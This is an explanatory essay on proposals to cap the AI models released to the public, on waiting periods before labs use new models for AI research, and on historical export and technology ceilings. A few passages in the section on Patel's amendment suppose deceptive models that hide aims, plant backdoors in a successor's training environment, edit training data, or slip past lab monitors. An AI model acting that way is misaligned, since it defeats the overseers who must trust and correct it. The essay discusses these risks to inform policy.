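In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models had become better at helping to build the next ones. Anthropic expects this to continue, according to its updated share filing. In *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, Deutscher (2026) reports that the company believes its models will soon be able to speed up AI development "dramatically", and is considering whether people should have to approve some research tasks that models now do automatically.

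If public release is delayed, the capability gap between the labs' internal models and public ones is roughly the length of the delay multiplied by the speed of progress. If progress becomes three times as fast, the gap triples, even though users wait no longer for each model. This is easier to see when the gap is measured in model generations rather than points on an index.

| Time the labs take per generation | How far behind the public is with a three-month delay | Delay that would keep the public half a generation behind | How far behind the public is after a year under a fixed ceiling |
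|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | half a generation | 3 months | 2 generations |
| 3 months | 1 generation | 6 weeks | 4 generations |
| 1½ months | 2 generations | 3 weeks | 8 generations |

In the last row, a lab would have to finish its safety tests, classifiers and contracts in three weeks to keep the public where it was at the start. Models could speed up some of that work too, but outside evaluators and government agencies would still need time. Patel suspects that the delay itself will get longer, in which case users would fall behind for both reasons.

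The table assumes that every generation is an equally large improvement. If the labs start calling smaller improvements new generations, the public could be eight generations behind without missing much.

### Whether labs would keep research models to themselves

In interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025, half of the 20 researchers with a clear view expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Of all 25 participants, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

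The reasons interviewees gave closely match the two predictions about a ceiling. In twelve interviews, they cited the risk of helping competitors as a reason to withhold a model. In ten, they cited the shortage of computing power, since a lab can't use the same capacity for both customers and research. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. In six, they mentioned security or the danger that others would copy the model. As reasons to release a model, interviewees cited the need for revenue and investors in ten interviews, and in seven the possibility that a government would stop a lab from keeping it secret.

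The interviewers invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and found some of them through personal contacts, so the group may not be typical. They also used Claude to sort some of the answers into categories.

Events since then have given more support to the minority view. Astra, which Sottiaux said sped up OpenAI's own work, went on sale to everyone on 3 September. Anthropic also released Fable to the public, but limited how much it helps with frontier AI research. Neither release shows what a lab would do with a model that could replace its researchers altogether, which is when most of the reasons for secrecy would be strongest.

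### Limits on what labs do with their own models

A public ceiling doesn't restrict how labs use their models internally, so people who worry about recursive self-improvement have proposed rules for the labs instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier.

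The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The lab could sell the model during that time, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He doesn't object to labs using AI to filter data and speed up calculations, as they have for years.

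Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. This goes somewhat further than Anthropic's position in October, when, by Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, the only step it was willing to take alone was to admit the evaluators.

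The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was not impressed by the 14-day waits. He calculated that they would add up to 84 days if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a model that nobody can stop. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome whether or not its competitors do the same.

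His calculation assumes that the lab makes no progress while it waits. Its staff could keep working with the previous model, so the real delay should be shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delay with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first milestone is an AI as good as the top human researchers, which could fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

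| Limit | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer waiting period, Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he acknowledged was generous. For the shorter one, he assumed that a lab would comply throughout the period of fastest progress.

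The first milestone is delayed by roughly one waiting period, however many generations come before it. This is probably because a lab under the rule always works with slightly old tools, which makes it slightly late, but it doesn't stop and restart with each generation. The delay then grows, because late research also produces the next tools late. By the same estimates, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of its research continued. Lifland thinks that figure is a little too low.

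Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By Lifland's estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would add two to five months. An agency could lengthen the wait, but a much longer one would be hard to maintain against rivals who didn't have to wait. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

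His group would rather limit the computing power that labs may use for AI research. Such a cap would work well alongside a public ceiling, because a lab that lost customers couldn't just shift the computers that had served them to research. Officials also wouldn't have to judge how dangerous each model is, as they would under the approach Amodei prefers, which is to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

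Amodei would also let the government block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. The June order affected Anthropic's internal work only by barring some of its foreign staff from two models. The broader power would let officials stop companies from using a model to build its successor, and Amodei wants a defined procedure for using it, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power despite "many huge problems", because he trusts the companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work. He doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

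### Public release as a condition of internal use

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Patel proposed amending the waiting period. Under his proposal, a lab couldn't use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. The lab could first take as long as it needed to make the model safe. It could also block help with weapons, cyberattacks and even frontier AI research. Anthropic, for instance, couldn't have used Mythos for AI research until Fable had been on sale for 90 days.

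The starting point makes a large difference. Suppose that Mythos Preview finished training on 24 February and that Fable counts as its public version. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company could have used Mythos to improve future models from 10 March. Under Amodei's proposal, it would have had to wait until sometime between 25 April and 25 May, and under Patel's, until 7 September, or 26 September if the time the government kept Fable offline did not count. Patel's proposal would therefore have given Anthropic a strong reason to release the model sooner, which is what Patel wants.

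He supports the amendment by arguing that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. In his view, the problems a lab must solve before a release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do AI research. If a lab's monitors can't catch its model helping a customer make a bioweapon, they certainly won't catch a swarm of agents hiding backdoors in the next model's training environment.

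A model can be too dangerous to release and still be useful inside a lab. One that does whatever anyone asks is dangerous in public, because somebody will ask it for a virus, but it could be an excellent research assistant for careful, well-vetted staff. To release it safely, the company needs safeguards that hold up against millions of strangers, some of whom will spend weeks trying to get past them. Inside the lab, it has to watch a limited number of employees, whom it can identify and dismiss. Misuse by outsiders and loss of control inside the lab are different risks, and a lab can manage one without managing the other.

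A model with hidden aims might write customers' emails perfectly for 90 days and then sabotage its successor. Public use would rarely give it a chance to attempt such sabotage, which is the behavior the lab most needs to know about. AdamYedidia found Patel's essay very convincing overall but doubted its claim that a quiet public release would show that a model was safe for recursive self-improvement. A public release would still expose some faults that internal testers missed.

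Patel's claim is much stronger when a lab withholds a model because it can't control the model. The employees who told Axios in November that their strongest models were unsafe to release worried mostly about models that deceive the people in charge of them. A deceptive model is more dangerous inside the lab, where it can edit training data, than in a public app that helps with everyday tasks such as planning a holiday. A lab that withholds a model over this concern has no good reason to let it work on the next one.

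A lab that worries only about misuse has a better excuse for withholding a model, but it can often address that worry by releasing the model with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable. The case is harder when the safeguards keep failing but the lab's own staff can use the model safely. Patel's amendment would then delay useful research for a reason that has little to do with the research.

The 90 days of public use would also give rivals time to distill the model before its own developer could use it for AI research. Patel suggests letting the public version refuse AI research. That would stop rivals from using it as a research assistant, but they could still train on its other answers. If Chinese labs didn't follow the same rule, they might benefit from an American model's release before the American lab did.

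The amendment would have its largest effect if combined with a permanent public ceiling. No model above the ceiling could ever complete its 90 days in public, so labs would have to build every later model with tools from below the ceiling. They could still train stronger models for other internal work, but they couldn't use them to build the next ones. With waiting periods alone, labs could use a hidden model for that purpose after a few months.

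## How earlier ceilings on public technology held

The US government has limited the speed of exported computers, the strength of exported encryption, the accuracy of the civilian GPS signal and the sharpness of commercial satellite images. In each case, better technology existed at the time. All of these limits later changed, but for different reasons, only some of which apply to AI.

### Fast computers

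In 1992, American companies needed a license to export any computer faster than 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Officials worried that other governments would use fast computers for military work, such as simulating nuclear tests. Customers inside the United States could buy computers of any speed. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records how the limit rose.

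| Date | License needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The 1992 and 1994 levels applied to exports in general. Later levels applied to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India, while sales to Iran, Iraq and Libya stayed essentially forbidden.

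The limit roughly doubled every year over the decade, mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of the Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips ran at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

Buyers could also get past the limit without a restricted machine. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. Clusters extended what ordinary computers could do, roughly as harnesses extend what AI models can do, and they also suited experts best. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, its owners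 had to schedule the work and move the data by hand.

American manufacturers warned that foreign competitors would take any sale they had to refuse, but the evidence for this was weak in the 1990s. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the study behind the 1996 increase in the ceiling for lacking good evidence that fast computers were uncontrollable. In testimony under the same title, GAO added that American companies had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in countries like China, which apparently couldn't get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions. So officials raised the ceiling while it may still have been working. They kept the controls, though, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) explains that the government was still restricting fast computers in June 2006, but with a new measure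 of speed.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Keys are strings of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. Until late 1996 the State Department generally let companies export commercial encryption with 40-bit keys. Microsoft's *Cryptography Export Restrictions* describes mail programs that used 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit or 56-bit keys abroad. There are about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

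No law limited the encryption that Americans could use among themselves. But software companies complained that developing separate products for home and abroad was impractical, so export limits could also restrict the encryption available to customers in the United States.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the US government relaxed its limits on encryption exports. In October 1996 it offered to allow exports of 56-bit encryption if the manufacturer promised to develop "key recovery" within two years. Key recovery gives a third party a spare key that the police can obtain. Businesses and privacy groups objected, and in 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed exports with keys of any length, after a technical review, to most customers outside seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism.

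The government still considered strong encryption dangerous in the wrong hands. It seems to have relaxed its export rules because foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American companies wanted to compete with them, and members of Congress had introduced bills to force a change. It was also losing some court cases. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the export rules violated the First Amendment by restricting speech in advance, although other courts had upheld similar rules. According to Harvard Law Review, the customer who sued over the Fable order made a related argument, that the model and its answers are "informational materials".

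Encryption kept improving while the export limit was in force. In 1997 the U.S. government's standards agency began work on a public standard with keys of 128 to 256 bits, and in October 2000 it chose a design. Foreigners got the weaker version throughout, but the limit didn't stop Americans from developing or using stronger encryption.

Key recovery resembles the condition on safeguards that let Fable return, because in both cases companies could sell a strong product if they built in a way to prevent misuse. Foreign encryption without a spare key made key recovery hard to defend, and open-weight models could likewise make limits on hacking hard to defend.

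### The civilian GPS signal

The limit on GPS comes closest to what Palmer feared, because it applied to the American public as well as to foreigners. The Defense Department built GPS for the military but also offered a free civilian signal worldwide. On 25 March 1990 it began adding errors to that signal, a practice called Selective Availability. The errors put civilian positions off by around 100 meters, according to a government fact sheet from 2000, *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. Military receivers could remove the errors.

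In September 1990, during the buildup to the Gulf War, the US government switched off the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal because its forces didn't have enough military receivers. It restored the errors in July 1991 and kept them, with minor exceptions, until 1 May 2000, so the basic civilian signal got no more accurate for most of a decade.

People who needed better positions found a way around the errors the government had added. In differential GPS, a station at a known location measures how far off the signal is and broadcasts a correction to nearby receivers. This reduced the error to between 1 and 7 meters, less than the 21 meters specified for the military signal. The government itself ran some of these stations, through the Coast Guard.

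The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) argued that an enemy capable of guiding weapons by GPS could use the same method. A differential station was cheap, took less than an hour to install and was hard to detect. The Defense Department thought enemies were more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy the stations. A ceiling can make an attack harder for many people without stopping the most capable attackers, and governments and their critics disagree about which matters more. The debate over AI and hacking involves the same disagreement.

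The council advised the government to immediately stop adding errors to the civilian GPS signal and to jam the signal in war zones instead. Another reason to stop was that the errors discouraged other countries from relying on GPS, according to a study for Congress that Lopez reported on.

The change took five more years. President Clinton said in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) that ending the errors would have "minimal impact on national security", and that the military had shown it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region. Existing receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight, without modification. In 2007, the government decided to buy future satellites that couldn't add the errors, according to the official page *Selective Availability*.

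Russia had its own navigation satellites, without deliberate errors, but Clinton didn't mention them when he lifted the ceiling on GPS accuracy. He lifted it because the military had another way to protect itself. For AI, the equivalent would be software secure enough to withstand a model like Mythos. In June, an official gave Axios a similar reason for reviewing such models before release, saying that security agencies first had to harden the country's defenses.

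### Commercial satellite images

Until June 2014, American companies could not sell commercial customers satellite images with a resolution finer than half a meter. Two of DigitalGlobe's five satellites were already taking sharper images, according to Via Satellite's *US Department of Commerce Eases Restrictions for DigitalGlobe Imagery Offering* (2014). Spaceflight Now reports that the company applied for a looser limit in May 2013 and pointed to sharper satellites that foreign governments planned to launch. Spatial Source's *US relaxes limit on satellite resolution* (2014) gives the new limit as 0.25 meters. DigitalGlobe could start selling the sharpest images from its next satellite six months after the satellite began operating, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*.

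Foreign competitors later persuaded the government to change the whole system. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) replaced most fixed limits with rules that depend on what other operators can offer:

- A company whose images are no better than those available abroad faces almost no restrictions.
- A company with only American competitors must also be ready to stop taking or distributing certain images if the government orders it to.
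- A company with an entirely new capability may face extra conditions for one year, or up to three with extensions. Only the secretary of defense or state can ask for longer.

NOAA, the Commerce Department agency that licenses these satellites, admitted that the old limits might have encouraged foreign competition. It also explained that raising a limit whenever a foreign company caught up would leave American companies "no better than tied for first place". In radar imaging, for example, American companies were limited to a resolution of half a meter while some foreign competitors were already selling images at 0.24 meters.

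In July 2023 NOAA let 39 of the temporary conditions expire and kept a small number at the defense secretary's request, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. The radar company Umbra then published an image at 16-centimeter resolution, which it called the sharpest yet from any commercial satellite, Defense Daily reports.

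A limit can come back without a new rule. On 4 April 2026, during the war with Iran, Planet Labs said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked it to, according to Shakil (2026). The company had already delayed such images by 14 days. It said the government had asked every satellite imaging company to do the same, but its competitor Vantor told Reuters that nobody had contacted it. According to Free Press Journal, some specialists thought Iran could get images through America's adversaries. By 5 July, about three months after the announcement, Planet Labs had restored its Middle East images, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 also began with a government request, but it ended much sooner.

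NOAA's approach would be fairly easy to adapt to AI. American labs could freely sell anything no stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone can download that model. A lab with a stronger model than any available elsewhere might have to accept temporary conditions. These would have to be much shorter than NOAA's, because at three months per generation, a one-year condition would cover four generations of models and a three-year condition would cover twelve.

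### Nuclear test data

These four cases could make ceilings seem to fall faster than they do, because technologies that a government keeps secret leave a much thinner public record than ones it eventually releases.

The ceiling on access to data from nuclear explosions has lasted. To simulate a nuclear test well, a country needs a fast computer, but it also needs data and computer code that come partly from real tests, which few countries have carried out. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the data as classified and closely guarded. They also recount how Russia reportedly evaded American export rules to install 16 IBM computers at the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. Because Russia had test data to use with them, it stood to gain far more from the machines than a country without such data. The American government could therefore let the computer limit rise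 nearly a thousandfold and still protect the test data, which mattered more.

The ceiling on nuclear test data has had several advantages. The few governments that hold the data have their own reasons to keep it from others. Anyone else who wants it has to test a nuclear weapon, which is expensive and hard to hide. Ordinary customers have no use for the data, so no industry lobbies for permission to sell it.

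General AI models have none of these advantages. Private companies build them, hundreds of millions of people use them, and training one causes no explosion that other countries can detect. Dangerous hacking skill resembles the earlier cases slightly more, because fewer people need it. But defenders are among those who do, and Zhipu matched the important part of Mythos Preview's ability within about four months. A narrow ceiling, such as one on detailed help with building a biological weapon, would probably last longer, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to buy that help.

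GPS also had a narrow restriction that outlasted the broad one. In 1995 the National Research Council advised the government to stop degrading the civilian signal but keep the more secure military signal encrypted. Civilians got nearly all the accuracy they wanted, while the military kept its protection against false signals. Fable's safeguards are meant to make a similar division.

### Road speed limits

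Palmer thought governments might adopt his comparison because speed limits offer "precedent for arbitrarily limiting technological advancement". They are poor precedent for that, because they restrict how fast people may drive on a particular road but don't stop manufacturers from building faster cars or drivers from buying them.

Speed limits also last for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. They protect people from cars on the same road, and the police can stop any of those cars, so a 65 mph limit still prevents accidents if a foreign company brings out a faster car. The limit on satellite images was different, because a foreign picture of a military base could do as much harm as an American one. Similarly, an American ceiling on public AI models would restrict American customers but would not protect a hospital from criminals who attack it with a foreign model.

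Laws against breaking into computers are a better match for speed limits, since they apply to what people do, whichever model they use. Fable's classifiers are more like a device that stops a car from going above a set speed. Such a device works as long as the owner can't remove it, but the owner of an open-weight model can remove its classifiers.

Speed limits apply to everyone on public roads, including Formula 1 drivers, but a ceiling on public AI models would exempt the companies that build them. A lab could use its strongest internal model to write software or do research, then compete with people who weren't allowed to buy that model.

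The earlier ceilings support Palmer's suspicion that the limit might eventually seem as low as an 8 mph speed limit does now. In his example, the road limit took 130 years to rise from somewhere below 8 mph to 65. The limit on exported computers rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years because computers improved much faster than cars did. AI is improving even faster than computers did.

### A restricted product that helps build its successor

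An accurate GPS position or a sharp satellite image does little to help anyone build a better satellite. Fast computers do help engineers design faster ones, but American engineers could still buy them under the export limits. A public ceiling on AI would keep strong research tools from everyone except the labs that made them and any organizations the government approved. The labs could use each hidden model to build the next one, so their lead might grow for as long as the ceiling lasted.

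Of the earlier cases, nuclear test data is the most similar to AI in this respect. A country that has the data can use fast computers to improve its weapons with fewer tests, or none, and hide its progress. The lack of customers and the difficulty of testing probably explain more of why the secrecy has lasted. But the similarity still makes the four ceilings that moved a less reliable guide to AI than they first appear.

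An AI lab may feel less commercial pressure to get a ceiling raised than DigitalGlobe did. DigitalGlobe couldn't use its sharpest images to design a better satellite, so it had good reason to ask for permission to sell them. An AI lab can profit from a model it isn't allowed to sell by using it for research. If the lab expected that research to put it far ahead of its competitors, it might not press the government to raise the ceiling. In 2026, though, Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed to sell their new models.

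Outsiders could still raise the level of public AI through better harnesses or foreign models, as they did for earlier technologies with clusters and differential GPS, because neither depends on what an American lab wants. The earlier cases are therefore a better guide to how long a fixed ceiling would last than to how far ahead the labs would be when it ended. When Clinton ended the GPS errors, civilians nearly caught up with the military in one night because the military's accuracy had not been improving quickly in the meantime. After several years of a government ceiling on AI, the public could catch up that quickly only if the labs chose to sell their best models once it was lifted.
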